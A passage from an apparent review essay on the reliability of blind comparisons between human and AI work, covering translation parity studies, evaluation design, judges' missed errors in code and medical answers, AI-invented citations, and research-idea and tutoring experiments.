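The result for accuracy on whole articles is less secure than it looks, because the significance test treats every choice as independent even though four judges made them all. They chose the human version 104 times and the machine's 74 times. If two choices by the same judge correlated at only 0.05, this difference would no longer be significant. The difference for fluency (99 to 44) would still be significant after the same correction.

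Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, found a different problem. Journalists had written only half of the test sentences in Chinese. Human translators had translated the other half from English for the test, so Microsoft's system was translating those sentences back into English. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing, which makes it easier for a machine to translate.

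Toral and colleagues had five judges rank three translations of each sentence, one human, one from Microsoft and one from Google. The judges could also see the neighbouring sentences. The rankings were turned into TrueSkill scores, which, like Elo ratings, give each competitor one number. On sentences originally written in Chinese, the human translation scored 1.94 and Microsoft's 1.20, a significant difference. On sentences originally written in English, Microsoft's scored higher, at 1.06 to the human translation's 0.77, but the difference was not significant.

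They also went back to the crowd workers' original scores and separated the sentences first written in Chinese from the others. The human translation was about five points ahead on the Chinese sentences but had no lead on the others, which made up half of the test and hid the difference when all the scores were combined. This is probably the most damaging evidence against the parity claim, because it requires no new judges or rules.

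The evidence about expertise is weaker. Two professional translators scored the human translation well above Microsoft's (2.25 to 1.20), while three language-technology researchers who spoke both languages saw a smaller gap (1.32 to 0.94) that was not significant. The professionals also agreed with each other more, with a kappa of 0.25 against 0.13. But there was only one pair of professionals, and one of them was a native English speaker, while all three researchers were native Chinese speakers. Native command of English, as well as professional training, could explain some of the difference.

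### A second human translation

Members of both groups then worked together on *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020). They ordered another professional translation from a different agency, which edited it heavily to make the English fluent. Professional translators again chose the more accurate version.

| Machine translation against | Judges saw | Machine preferred | Tie | Human preferred |
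|---|---|---|---|---|
| First human translation | Single sentences | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% |
| First human translation | Whole articles | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% |
| Second human translation | Single sentences | 34.6% | 18.8% | 46.6% |
| Second human translation | Whole articles | 41.0% | 9.0% | 50.0% |

Against the second translation, the machine did no worse when judged on whole articles than on single sentences. Its share of wins rose by about six points, because judges called fewer ties. The usual lesson from this dispute, that more context leads judges to favour the human, therefore holds for only one of the two human translations.

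The researchers also had judges compare the two human translations with each other, a control that most parity studies lack. On whole articles, judges found the first more accurate 64% of the time and the second 27%. That gap is much wider than the one between the first human translation and the machine. For accuracy, the choice of agency mattered more than the choice between a person and the machine.

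### Judges who mark errors

Judges who are asked which translation is better must decide for themselves how much a clumsy phrase matters compared with a wrong word. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) fixed those weights in advance. Professional translators read ten versions of each document from the 2020 contest of WMT, the main machine translation conference, and marked the errors in each passage. The penalty was usually 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor one and 0.1 for a small punctuation slip.

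From English to German, three human translations took the first three places, with average penalties of 0.75, 0.91 and 1.41 per passage. The best machine's penalty was 2.02. WMT's judges, a mix of researchers and translators who gave overall scores, had ranked the third-place translation last. From Chinese to English, WMT's crowd workers had also ranked a human translation last of the nine they scored. The professionals ranked it second of ten, with a penalty of 3.62 against 5.03 for the best machine.

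Freitag and colleagues also had a separate group of professionals score each passage from 0 to 6 without marking errors. This group, too, ranked every human translation above every machine translation. Crowd workers using the same scale ranked the two human translations from Chinese second and seventh. Changing the judges was enough to put the human translations on top, and marking errors made their lead clearer.

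### Where the machines stand now

Machine translation has since overtaken many human translations under the stricter rules. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, collected WMT results in which experts had marked errors in both human and machine translations. In 2022 and 2023, a human translation came first for five of six language pairs. In 2024, no human translation came first for any of the three pairs, and the four included ranked second, sixth, eighth and ninth.

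The 2025 contest covered more languages. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the human translation was in the winning group for only six of fifteen language pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the other AI systems in fourteen of the pairs. The organisers deliberately chose difficult material. None of the main objections to the 2018 claim applies here, because the judges were professionals who worked with whole documents and every text was originally written in the language it was translated from.

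A low rank still doesn't measure how far the best human translators have fallen behind. The human version is ranked against a dozen or more systems at once, and the best of many systems is harder to beat than a typical one. The human translations also vary in quality. In 2023 the one from Chinese to English came twelfth of sixteen, and the experts found errors in 87% of its passages. A better translator's version would probably have ranked higher.

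Comparisons with people are harder to interpret in the 2026 contest. WMT (2026) told entrants in a related task that any reference translations would be machine output that people had corrected or that software had selected and checked. *In the Blind* (2026) describes one such set, which WMT's judges scored alongside the other systems under the name PseudoRef. Because these references are partly machine-made, beating one doesn't show how a system compares with a person translating from scratch.

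### Seeing the answers together or separately

Judges can score each answer alone or see the alternatives side by side, and their preferences can reverse between the two. The psychologist Christopher Hsee, who studied such reversals in 1996, called these set-ups *separate evaluation* and *joint evaluation*. He argued that some qualities are hard to assess without something to compare them with. A student who reads one answer about the swim race to Alcatraz can tell whether it is pleasant to read, but may not notice that it leaves out an exception until they see another answer that includes it.

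In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) varied how many translations evaluators saw on the screen at a time, from one to four. Nine AI systems and one professional had translated 38 documents from English to Japanese. Other professional translators marked errors and gave scores from 0 to 100.

| Translations on screen | Human score | Gemini 2.5 Pro score | Human rank out of ten |
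|---|---|---|---|
| One | 75.5 | 80.4 | 5th |
| Three | 81.3 | 83.2 | 3rd |
| Four | 81.1 | 82.5 | 3rd |

Every translation scored higher when judges saw three at a time than when they saw one, but the human translation gained 5.8 points while the AI systems gained an average of 3.8. The change in rank is less impressive than the change in score, because only one point separated third place from fifth when judges saw the translations one at a time. The result also comes from only one human translation in one language pair.

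Judges who saw three translations at once also worked faster, taking 54 seconds per passage instead of 78, and two judges' scores for the same translation differed by 17 points on average instead of 20. WMT (2026) planned to use this kind of evaluation for its next contest. A translation scored slightly lower, by about half a point on average, when a stronger one was on the screen, so the researchers grouped translations at random.

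Joint evaluation doesn't reveal every difference. The professionals who saw both translations of isolated Chinese news sentences still had no clear preference, because comparing two translations of a sentence can't replace reading the rest of the article.

In a paired comparison, judges always see both answers together (joint evaluation), whereas a patient or student normally sees only one. Joint evaluation is probably better for finding out which answer is more complete, but it may exaggerate how much the difference matters to someone who sees only one answer.

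### A reference answer, and the order on the page

Some designs give the judge a reference answer to mark against. This helps judges who don't know the subject, but it can lead them to reward answers for resembling the reference. According to Kim and colleagues, Fomicheva and Specia showed in 2016 that the ranking of translation systems changes significantly with the choice of reference. Ma and colleagues later found that poor references increase the bias and reduce agreement.

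This may help explain why WMT's crowd workers ranked a human translation last in 2020. In the Chinese-to-English contest, they scored translations against an English reference instead of the Chinese original. A good translation that is worded differently from the reference can look inaccurate to a judge who can't read the original.

Kim and colleagues tested software that scores translations against a reference. They changed names in the reference, for instance replacing a little-known painter with Pablo Picasso, and left the translations alone. This reversed the order of up to 8 of the 36 pairs among nine translation systems. Native speakers also compared clean and corrupted references alongside the original text. Across all kinds of corruption, not only changed names, they preferred the clean reference 99.8% of the time and called the rest ties. A judge who can read the original, and does,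 is therefore well protected against a bad reference.

A similar problem could affect legal or medical answers. A professor who reads one sound argument and then marks an answer that makes another sound argument may think the second misses the point. Presenting the answers as a blind pair, with neither treated as a model answer, avoids most of this problem.

The order of answers on the page is easier to deal with. Zouhar and colleagues expected position to affect scores but found very little difference between positions. Where judges do favour a position, researchers can randomise the order. Suppose judges truly prefer the AI answer 60% of the time, but in one comparison out of ten they choose the answer on the left regardless of its content. The AI answer will win 64% of comparisons if it is always on the left, 54% if it is always on the right, and 59% if its position is random. Randomising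 removes the unfair advantage, but the left-hand choices still pull the result slightly towards 50%, as any other random error would.

The order of the problems can matter too, especially when judges try to work out who wrote what. In a study of physics proposals discussed below, one reviewer guessed that an AI had written a text because the reviewer had "already selected two humans".

### Length, layout and citations

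Earlier studies, including the law professors' style analysis, mostly adjusted for length by calculation, which can't fully separate the effect of length from that of content. GDPval's results differ by file type, and there it is similarly hard to separate the effect of layout from that of content.

In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate anonymous answers from several AI systems in three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on fluency, clear structure and plausible-looking citations. They also confused criteria that were supposed to be separate, such as correctness and relevance. This fits the concern that a tired or overloaded judge will give credit for appearance. However, the researchers changed both the tasks and the scoring forms between rounds and included no human answers, so the study can't show how many votes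 a citation adds, or whether AI answers gain more from citations than human ones do.

In a fairly simple direct experiment, researchers could show some judges an answer with two references and others the same answer with six, where the extra four are real but support nothing new. Any rise in the win rate would be due to the number of citations. They could test headings and bullet points the same way. Length is the hardest to isolate, because added text either changes the content or is padding, which a good judge should mark down.

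### Whether blinding holds

Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues (2026), in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, did more than most to blind their reviewers. They collected 32 one-page research proposals, eight by researchers and 24 by AI systems from mid-2025. All followed the same template, with no more than five steps and a method section under 300 words. ChatGPT corrected typing and grammar errors in the human proposals. Four faculty members or senior postdocs then reviewed all the proposals with names removed.

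The reviewers still identified 79% of the AI proposals and 72% of the human ones. Neither percentage is precise, because the second comes from only 32 judgments and individual reviewers' accuracy ranged from 59% to 88%. But the reviewers were clearly doing more than guessing. Someone who called every proposal AI would have been wrong about all the human ones.

Many of the reviewers' clues had nothing to do with grammar, and hiding them would mean changing the plan itself. The reviewers took a proposal for human work if it cited particular papers, used odd insider jargon such as "donuts" and "blobs", or had a modest, feasible aim. They suspected an AI when the timeline used round numbers or the list of tools included irrelevant ones.

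Recognition didn't lead to a visible preference. On a five-point scale, the reviewers gave the human proposals an average of 3.52 and the AI proposals 3.51. However, the reviewers had to guess who wrote each proposal before scoring it, so they were already thinking about authorship when they chose a score. The AI proposals may have been better and lost points for being recognisable, or worse and gained some. The averages can't be used to distinguish either case from no effect. The four reviewers were also co-authors of the paper and knew what it was about.

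On the same 32 proposals, human judges scored AI and human work about equally, but automated judges clearly favored the AI proposals. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the AI proposals 4.47 and the human ones 3.59, and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro gave them 4.41 and 3.47. Both identified every author correctly. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, recognized only 67% of the AI proposals as AI-written but still scored the AI proposals half a point higher on average. The preference also remained when an automated judge scored the proposals before guessing who wrote them. Something about AI writing probably raises these judges' scores whether or not they identify it.

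Liu and colleagues add that the AI's advantage was largest where the human proposal was weakest, with a correlation of −0.95 across the eight projects. Most of this correlation comes from how the advantage is calculated. It is the AI score minus the human score, so a low human score automatically raises it. If the two scores were unrelated and the AI averages varied half as much as the human scores, the correlation would still be about −0.89. The reviewers preferred the human proposal in five of the eight projects, which is a simpler reason to be cautious about the equal averages.

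### Recognised and still preferred

Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, paired AI answers with real answers from the question-and-answer sites Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. They asked 100 annotators separately which answer in each pair seemed more human-written and which they would rather like or endorse. The AI answer seemed less human in 93.3% of 134 comparisons, but the annotators preferred it in 60.4%. So in more than half of the comparisons, they must have preferred the answer that seemed less human.

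Judges in this study nearly always had a good idea which answer came from the AI, so this is good evidence that recognising an AI answer need not turn people against it. It also weakens a common defence of blind trials, that the AI must have won on merit because judges didn't know which answer was which.

The 60.4% win rate could overstate or understate how often truly blind judges would choose the AI answer. Judges recognised the AI answer in 93.3% of comparisons. If recognition makes them ten percentage points less likely to choose it, the win rate without recognition would be about 70%, a large lead. If recognition makes them ten points more likely to choose it, the rate would be about 51%, close to parity. Researchers can't tell which is right without knowing how believing that an AI wrote an answer affects judges' choices, which experiments with explicit labels try to measure.

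Zhang and colleagues asked both questions on the same screen and acknowledge that one may have influenced the other. The human answers were also an uneven standard, because the benchmark included answers from four levels of popularity for each question and so probably included some that few readers had liked.

Researchers should therefore ask judges to guess who wrote each answer, but only after they have given all their verdicts. They can then compare the win rate in pairs where the judge guessed correctly with the rate in the other pairs. But judges may recognise an AI answer more easily when it is unusually good or unusually bad, so the two groups may also differ in quality.

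### Rewriting the answers in one style

Experimenters can rewrite both answers in the same style before judges see them, much as King and Worthington did with peer reviews. Rewriting often fails to hide who wrote each answer, and it can remove things that judges ought to reward.

Zhang and colleagues rewrote AI answers to make them read less like AI. They had found that AI answers aimed at popularity contain more explicit claims, reasons and steps, whereas popular human answers tend to have more feeling and more memorable phrasing. Their method replaces passages that over-explain with less formulaic text. The rewritten answers seemed more human than the real human answers in 31.1% of comparisons, up from 6.7%, so annotators still picked out the real answer more than two times in three. The preference rate was 67.4%, slightly higher than before, though the uncertainty ranges overlap.

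AI-sounding prose evidently wasn't why people preferred those answers. However, the rewriting was meant to bring the answers closer to what readers like, so it may have improved them as well as disguising them, and the human answers weren't rewritten in this way.

Rewriting can also damage the content. The agency that produced the second human translation of the Chinese news had edited it heavily for fluency. In a sample of 150 sentences, Läubli and colleagues found that this translation left out part of the meaning in 62, compared with 22 for the first human translation and 34 for the machine translation. The two human translations came from different agencies, so the editing may not be the only cause. But an editor who smooths a sentence can easily drop a qualification that seemed unnecessary, and a language model asked to rewrite a medical answer could do the same.

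A rewriter can also improve a weak answer. If a professor's hurried explanation gives the right rule but in a confusing order, the rewriter may fix the order. The comparison then measures the rewriter's ability to explain as well as the professor's knowledge. This matters to a student choosing where to ask a question, because the student would get the professor's explanation in its original order.

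Rewriting is therefore most useful as an additional condition. Researchers could have one editor rewrite all the answers, check that no facts have changed, and then have some judges compare the originals and others compare the rewritten versions. If the AI won 75% of the comparisons between originals and 60% of those between rewritten versions, the 15-point difference would measure how much of its lead depended on what the editor removed. That part of the lead may still have been deserved, because clear organisation helps readers as well as impressing judges. Rewriting would make little sense for translations, where the choice of words is much of what the judges are comparing.

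## Checks against correctness and real outcomes

A law professor who doesn't notice a misstated rule in the AI's answer about the swim race will vote for that answer as readily as if the rule were right. If most professors would miss the same mistake, adding judges or rewriting both answers in one style won't expose it. Researchers then need evidence that doesn't depend on the judges' opinions, such as an answer key, experimental results or students' test scores.

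### What a missed error does to the win rate

A preference for the AI answer is evidence of quality only as far as judges can detect the errors that matter. Suppose the human answer is always right and the AI answer contains a serious error in a share e of cases. Judges notice a share d of those errors and choose the human answer whenever they do. When they notice nothing wrong, they choose the AI answer in a share s of cases, because it is fuller or better written. The win rate is then

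s(1 − ed)

Suppose a polished system makes errors in 40% of its answers and a plainer system makes errors in 10%. When judges notice no error, the polished system wins 75% of comparisons and the plainer one wins 60% (their values of s). An answer loses if judges notice an error in it. If judges notice every error, the polished system wins 45% of comparisons overall and the plainer one wins 54%. If they notice only 30% of errors, the systems win 66% and 58%, so the less accurate system looks better. Judges have to notice more than 62.5% of errors for the more accurate system to win more often.

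To measure d, researchers have to show judges answers that the researchers already know are wrong. They also have to include some right answers, because a judge who rejects everything would catch every error.

### Programming answers with known mistakes

Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, put 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They checked its answers sentence by sentence against the accepted human answers, official documentation and tutorials, which took about 216 hours. They found at least one error in 52% of ChatGPT's answers. That figure is out of date, since GPT-3.5 is several generations old. There is also no comparable figure for the human answers, because the researchers used them as part of the standard instead of marking them in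 the same way.

Many of the errors were hard to see at a glance. More than half of the wrong answers were based on a misunderstanding of the question. Only 2% of the errors in the code were syntax errors, which a computer rejects immediately. Nearly half were logic errors, which can produce a program that runs but does the wrong thing.

The researchers then gave twelve programmers, most of them students, pairs of answers to eight of the questions. ChatGPT was wrong on five and right on three. Each programmer had twenty minutes and got through about five questions, rating both answers and then choosing one. They could run code and search the web, but not consult Stack Overflow or ChatGPT.

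The programmers chose the human answer 65% of the time and ChatGPT's 35%. They also rated the human answers as more correct, at 4.41 out of 5 against 3.21, so the win rate alone would have correctly indicated which source was more accurate. But they failed to identify 39% of the wrong answers, and ChatGPT's answer was wrong in 77% of the cases where they preferred it.

ChatGPT was wrong on five of the eight questions, so if the programmers had paid no attention to correctness, about 63% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred would have been wrong. The actual figure was 77%. If the 56 comparisons were spread evenly over the questions, ChatGPT won about 15 of the 35 in which it was wrong and about 5 of the 21 in which it was right. It would be remarkable if wrong answers really had an advantage, but with only eight questions, one poor human answer could produce the whole difference.

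Seven of the twelve programmers said that ChatGPT's logical and thorough explanations had convinced them. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, although Kabir and colleagues found no significant link between familiarity with a topic and missing an error in it. The errors they missed tended to be ones that a programmer could find only by running the code or reading long documentation. Few people would do much of either with about four minutes for each pair of answers, so the 39% miss rate applies to hurried programmers and might be much lower if they had an hour.

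Four of the programmers said they had looked for mistakes by comparing the two answers. This is an advantage of the side-by-side design, because a judge can look for mistakes where the answers contradict each other.

### Medical advice that readers can't check

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, later retitled *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, measured how well readers who can't test medical advice tell good advice from bad. They took 150 patient questions, with doctors' replies, from the online health service HealthTap and had GPT-3, an older model, answer the same questions. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate, choosing yes, maybe or no. The researchers classed 56% of the answers as highly accurate and 44% as inaccurate.

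Members of the public then each saw ten answers, drawn from thirty written by doctors, thirty accurate AI answers and thirty inaccurate AI answers. In the main experiment, 96 people rated the answers one at a time, without knowing whether a doctor or an AI had written them.

| Average rating | Accurate AI | Inaccurate AI | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthy (1 to 5) | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
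| Complete and satisfactory (1 to 5) | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |

Readers rejected 13% of the inaccurate AI answers as invalid, compared with 5% of the accurate ones and 19% of the doctors' answers. They were slightly better than chance at telling accurate AI answers from inaccurate ones, but not nearly good enough to protect themselves. The inaccurate AI answers did not differ significantly from the doctors' on any of these ratings, so a cautious interpretation is that the public found them about equally convincing.

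One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, explained that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, and described the tube that treats it. GPT-3 replied that the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. A reader without the doctor's knowledge couldn't tell from GPT-3's reply that it was wrong, and its caution makes it sound responsible.

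PsyPost's *Startling study finds people overtrust AI generated medical advice* raises an objection also made about the Reddit trials, that the doctors were volunteers and probably didn't give their best answers. Some of their replies were hard to read because of typing errors and abrupt notes, and readers said they understood them less well. This weakens the comparison between AI and doctors, but not the comparison between accurate and inaccurate AI answers, which shows how poorly readers detect errors.

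The standard of accuracy is a more serious problem. An answer that one physician called accurate and three called "maybe" accurate went into the inaccurate group, so that group included doubtful advice as well as plainly wrong advice. The physicians also knew they were rating an AI. When three of them later rated the doctors' answers, they gave the AI significantly lower marks for accuracy than the doctors. Six other physicians, who did not know the sources, found no significant difference. These were different people, so knowing the source may not fully explain the lower marks. But if it made the first physicians too strict, some of the "inaccurate" answers were acceptable, and the figures make the public look more gullible than it was.

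### Invented evidence in an argument

A reader can follow every step of an argument and still not know that one of its facts is false. In *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing*, Cun, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave 129 students at a Chinese university two passages about family education and children's critical thinking. Both came from drafts of the same student's paper. He produced one with Baidu's chatbot, Wenxin Yiyan, and wrote the other himself. The chatbot's passage was clear and well organised but cited studies that did not exist. The student's passage was livelier and used familiar examples, but was opinionated and loosely argued.

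The students rated the logical argument in each passage from 1 to 5. Of these students, 54% rated the human passage higher, 26% rated the AI passage higher, and 20% gave both the same score. In a later survey of other students at the university, 50% favoured the human passage and 32% favoured the AI passage.

Cun and colleagues report that the students who rated the AI passage as good as the human one or better mistook its invented evidence for real research. There were 59 such students in the first experiment. The researchers inferred this from the students' written comments and didn't test whether each student believed the citations, so the finding doesn't give an exact rate of missed errors. The students who preferred the human passage may also have missed the invention, since they complained that the AI passage lacked concrete evidence, not that its evidence was fake.

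Eighty of the students first heard a half-hour lecture on logical argument. They scored the AI passage about the same as the other students did (3.46 against 3.56) but scored the human passage lower (3.78 against 4.20). This makes sense because training in logic helps readers see that a conclusion doesn't follow, but not that a study was never carried out. The lecture may not be the only cause, since those who heard it were undergraduates in writing classes and the others were master's students.

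At least nine in ten students guessed correctly which passage came from the AI. Recognising AI writing apparently doesn't lead people to check its sources, at least in a classroom exercise that doesn't ask them to. The researchers put most weight on prior beliefs, arguing that students who think AI can reason see better reasoning in its text. However, they asked about those beliefs after the students had rated the passages, so enjoying the AI passage might well have led a student to speak more highly of AI writing.

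### Research ideas before and after the work

A research proposal has no answer key, but researchers can test it by carrying it out. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) first ran a blind comparison of AI and human proposals in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle language. They paid 49 researchers to write one idea each on topics such as reducing bias or improving factual accuracy, and an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics. A language model then rewrote all the proposals in one style. In a small test, experts guessed correctly only half the time whether a proposal came from the AI or a human, so the blinding seems to have worked better than it did for the physics proposals.

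Seventy-nine experts wrote 298 reviews, scoring each proposal individually on a scale of 1 to 10. They rated the AI's ideas as significantly more novel than the human ones, and perhaps a little less feasible.

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), the same team then tested those ratings by having 43 researchers each carry out an idea chosen at random from their preferred topics, without knowing whether a person or an AI had proposed it. The researchers spent 103 hours on average, and each submitted working code and a four-page paper. They could change details such as the data used, but not the central method. Fifty-eight experts then reviewed the finished papers, also without knowing where the ideas came from.

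| Average score (1 to 10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI's ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures before the work was done, but lower on all four afterwards. Effectiveness is the most informative measure, because the first reviewers had to predict whether a method would work, while the second reviewers had experimental results. The first reviewers' predictions were right on average for human ideas but almost two points too high for AI ideas.

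The larger fall for AI ideas was statistically significant on every measure. The final human lead was significant on most measures when Si and colleagues treated all 181 reviews as independent, but not on any measure when they averaged the reviews of each project and compared the 43 projects. The second calculation is better, since reviews of the same project aren't independent. So the study is good evidence that reviewers had overrated the AI's ideas, but much weaker evidence that the human ideas were better.

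The early scores were also poor predictors of which individual ideas would do well. The correlation between early and later overall scores was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ideas. With so few projects, these figures are imprecise, and the true correlation for AI ideas could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.3. Disagreement among reviewers also pushes such correlations toward zero. Still, the results make it unlikely that a blind expert reading of a proposal is a good guide to its outcome.

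The reviewers' comments help explain the gap. Many of the first reviewers had assumed the experiments would succeed. One wrote, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper." After the work was done, reviewers found missing comparisons, weak results and high computing costs, problems that almost nobody had mentioned at the proposal stage. One AI proposal relied on a data set that turned out not to exist.

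The AI also proposed work that sounded impressive but was impractical. Six of its 24 ideas called for experts or native speakers to rate the results, but the researchers who carried them out used an automated judge instead, to save time and money. A reviewer had praised one proposal's use of native speakers as a possible major contribution, and a later reviewer criticised the finished paper for lacking human ratings. Replacing the human raters could have made the comparison unfair to the AI, but leaving out the six ideas didn't change the conclusions.

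Selection may also have contributed. Each human writer submitted one idea, while the AI system generated 4,000 on each topic. About 5% of those remained after near-duplicates were removed, and only the top-ranked ones reached the reviewers. Ranking ideas by reading them tends to favor the ones that read best. WebGPT's answers went through a similar filter, and the same concern applies wherever a system chooses its best attempt by predicted appeal.

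Even the final scores are opinions, though far better informed ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and newer systems may propose better research. But a blind reading of their proposals couldn't establish that, because the reviewers would still have to guess what happens when someone tries them.

### Lesson plans and what students learned

Teaching can be judged by how much students improve, which doesn't depend on a reviewer's opinion. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) measured how much 2,383 students improved on questions modelled on the GRE, a test for admission to graduate school in the United States. Each student took a mathematics or verbal test, then a second test with new questions. Between the tests, students spent an hour chatting with one of the study's AI tutors or speaking to an expert human tutor by video, while a control group watched unrelated videos.

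After adjustment for starting scores, students with human tutors improved by an average of 14.9 percentage points. Average gains with twelve AI tutors ranged from 12.1 to 16.0 points. The control group improved by 7.8 points, probably because all students had reviewed their mistakes on the first test. Overall, students gained 0.58 points less with AI tutors than with human ones, with a 90% interval from 2.18 points less to 1.03 more.

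Northcutt and colleagues call this equivalent because the whole interval lies within 4.09 points of zero. That supports a claim of parity better than the 2018 translation team's failure to find a significant difference. But the margin is generous, since 4.09 points is more than half of what human tutoring added over the control group. Equivalence also held for mathematics but not for the verbal test alone, where human tutors were about two points ahead. The study had only 140 human tutoring sessions, and most of them shared a tutor or student with another session.

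In a second study, 51 experienced GRE tutors compared pairs of lesson plans that AI systems had written for the same student, without knowing which system wrote each plan. They judged each plan's choice and order of topics, allocation of time and practice problems. Their 2,028 reviews can show whether experts prefer the AI tutors that teach best. Because no plan came from a human tutor, the reviews can't show whether the experts would have preferred a person's plan to an AI's.

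The experts' preferences did not visibly match the learning gains. The experts had clear favourites, particularly Anthropic's Opus models, and most differences in their preferences between systems were too large to be chance. But learning gains did not differ detectably among the twelve AI tutors (p = 0.755). Opus 4.8, at a very high reasoning setting, ranked first for learning with 16.0 points, while Opus 5 ranked tenth with 12.6. Some systems whose plans the experts disliked still produced gains comparable to human tutoring.

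This doesn't prove that the experts were wrong about the plans. Each AI tutor's average gain was uncertain by more than two points either way, so the study could easily have missed a real difference of three points between two tutors, even if the experts' preferences reflected it. A good plan may also matter less than the hour of conversation that follows it, or it may help students months later, which the researchers didn't measure.

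Reply speed doesn't seem to explain why tutors with poor plans did well, although Northcutt and colleagues suspect that quick replies made up for weak plans. In mathematics sessions, students who got faster replies sent more messages, those who sent more messages solved more practice problems, and those who solved more problems improved more. But across the twelve tutors, reply time had no relation to average learning gain (rank correlation −0.007).

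### Whether greater accuracy solves the problem

The studies with the most alarming numbers used GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and AI answers have become far more accurate since then. When serious errors are rare, a system's win rate hardly changes if judges miss them. If a system with an s of 75% makes serious errors in 2% of its answers, its win rate is 75% when judges notice none of them and 73.5% when they notice all of them.

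The simple model assumed that the human answer was always right, but people writing quickly make mistakes too. If the AI is more accurate than the person, the bias can reverse, so that inattentive judges hide the AI's advantage. Suppose the AI is wrong in 2% of cases and the person in 10%, and that judges otherwise have no preference. The AI would win 54% of comparisons with judges who caught every error, but only 50% with judges who caught none.

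Little direct evidence from 2026 shows that blind preference agrees with verified correctness. The closest comes from StudentBench, where students could press a button to dispute the AI's answer to a practice problem. In mathematics, the systems whose practice problems the experts preferred also tended to have fewer disputes, with a rank correlation of 0.71. The correlation rose to 0.90 when Northcutt and colleagues used only the experts' verdicts on the accuracy of examples. So the experts' blind choices probably reflected real errors in mathematics, where a reviewer can work out the answer.

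On verbal questions, the correlations were weaker (0.32 and 0.41) and not significant. Students disputed only about 0.5% of the verbal answers, compared with 2.4% in mathematics, which left little variation for the experts' preferences to correlate with. The AI may have made fewer mistakes on verbal questions, or students may have found those mistakes harder to recognise. A dispute is only a student's opinion, and these students were still learning the material. The comparison also covers only twelve AI systems and no human authors.

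High average accuracy is not very reassuring if judges can't see the remaining errors. Training a system on people's choices will remove obvious mistakes first, because judges vote against answers that contain them. It doesn't discourage errors that no judge notices, so the total number of errors can fall while judges catch a smaller share of those that are left. A 2% error rate may also be far too high for drug doses, even if it is trivial in a summary of a web post.

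### Errors that judges can and can't see

Judges do best when they have everything they need to find an error. A translator can compare each sentence with the original, and a mathematics tutor can solve the practice problem. A programmer can find an error in a short piece of code by running it, if the judging procedure allows time and the test includes the case where the code fails.

Specialists can also recognize some errors from memory. A contracts professor should notice that an answer has the rule on revoking an offer backwards, and a physician should notice a dangerous dose. Members of the public mostly can't catch such errors, which is a good reason to trust the blind trials with professional judges more than ratings by patients or students, but only for errors covered by what the professionals remember.

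Expertise helps much less in telling whether a cited source exists. It is easy to find a study or court case by searching, but almost impossible to tell from a well-written paragraph whether it is real. The law professors compared answers quickly, which left little time to search. A change of procedure would help, such as requiring judges to open every source before they vote.

The physicians' low agreement about risk warnings suggests that even specialists find omissions hard to spot. A second answer helps only if it includes what the first one left out.

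When judges have to predict how well an answer will work, more time and better judges help only to a limited extent. A proposal may fail for reasons that only the experiment reveals, and a lesson that looks well organised to an expert may not teach a particular student much. The same is true of business advice, treatment plans and suggestions for revising a paper. A blind comparison can show which proposal experts would try first, but someone has to try both to learn which works better.

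Researchers could use an ordinary blind trial to measure how often judges catch particular kinds of error. They could take answers that specialists have confirmed as correct, insert a wrong dose in some and an invented reference in others, and mix them in with the rest. Suppose the judges catch 90% of the wrong doses but only 20% of the invented references. Their votes would then be good evidence that an answer's doses are correct but poor evidence that its references are real, however often the AI won.

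## Experiments that tell judges which answer is the machine's

Judges who recognise an AI answer by its style may mark it up or down for its origin, and a blind trial can't show which they do. Some researchers therefore show several groups of people the same text, but tell one group that a person wrote it, tell another that an AI wrote it, and tell a third nothing. Since the text is identical, any difference in average rating beyond chance must come from the label.

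Asking judges who they think wrote an answer doesn't establish whether that belief affects their opinion of it. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, licensed psychologists and psychotherapists assessed unlabelled psychological advice and guessed who had written it. They couldn't tell the AI's advice from the experts', and overall they preferred the AI's. Yet 93.55% preferred whichever advice they believed came from an expert. Their belief may have improved their opinion of the advice, or they may have liked the advice first and concluded that an expert wrote it. Assigning labels at random rules out the second explanation, because a judge's opinion of the advice can't affect which label it gets.

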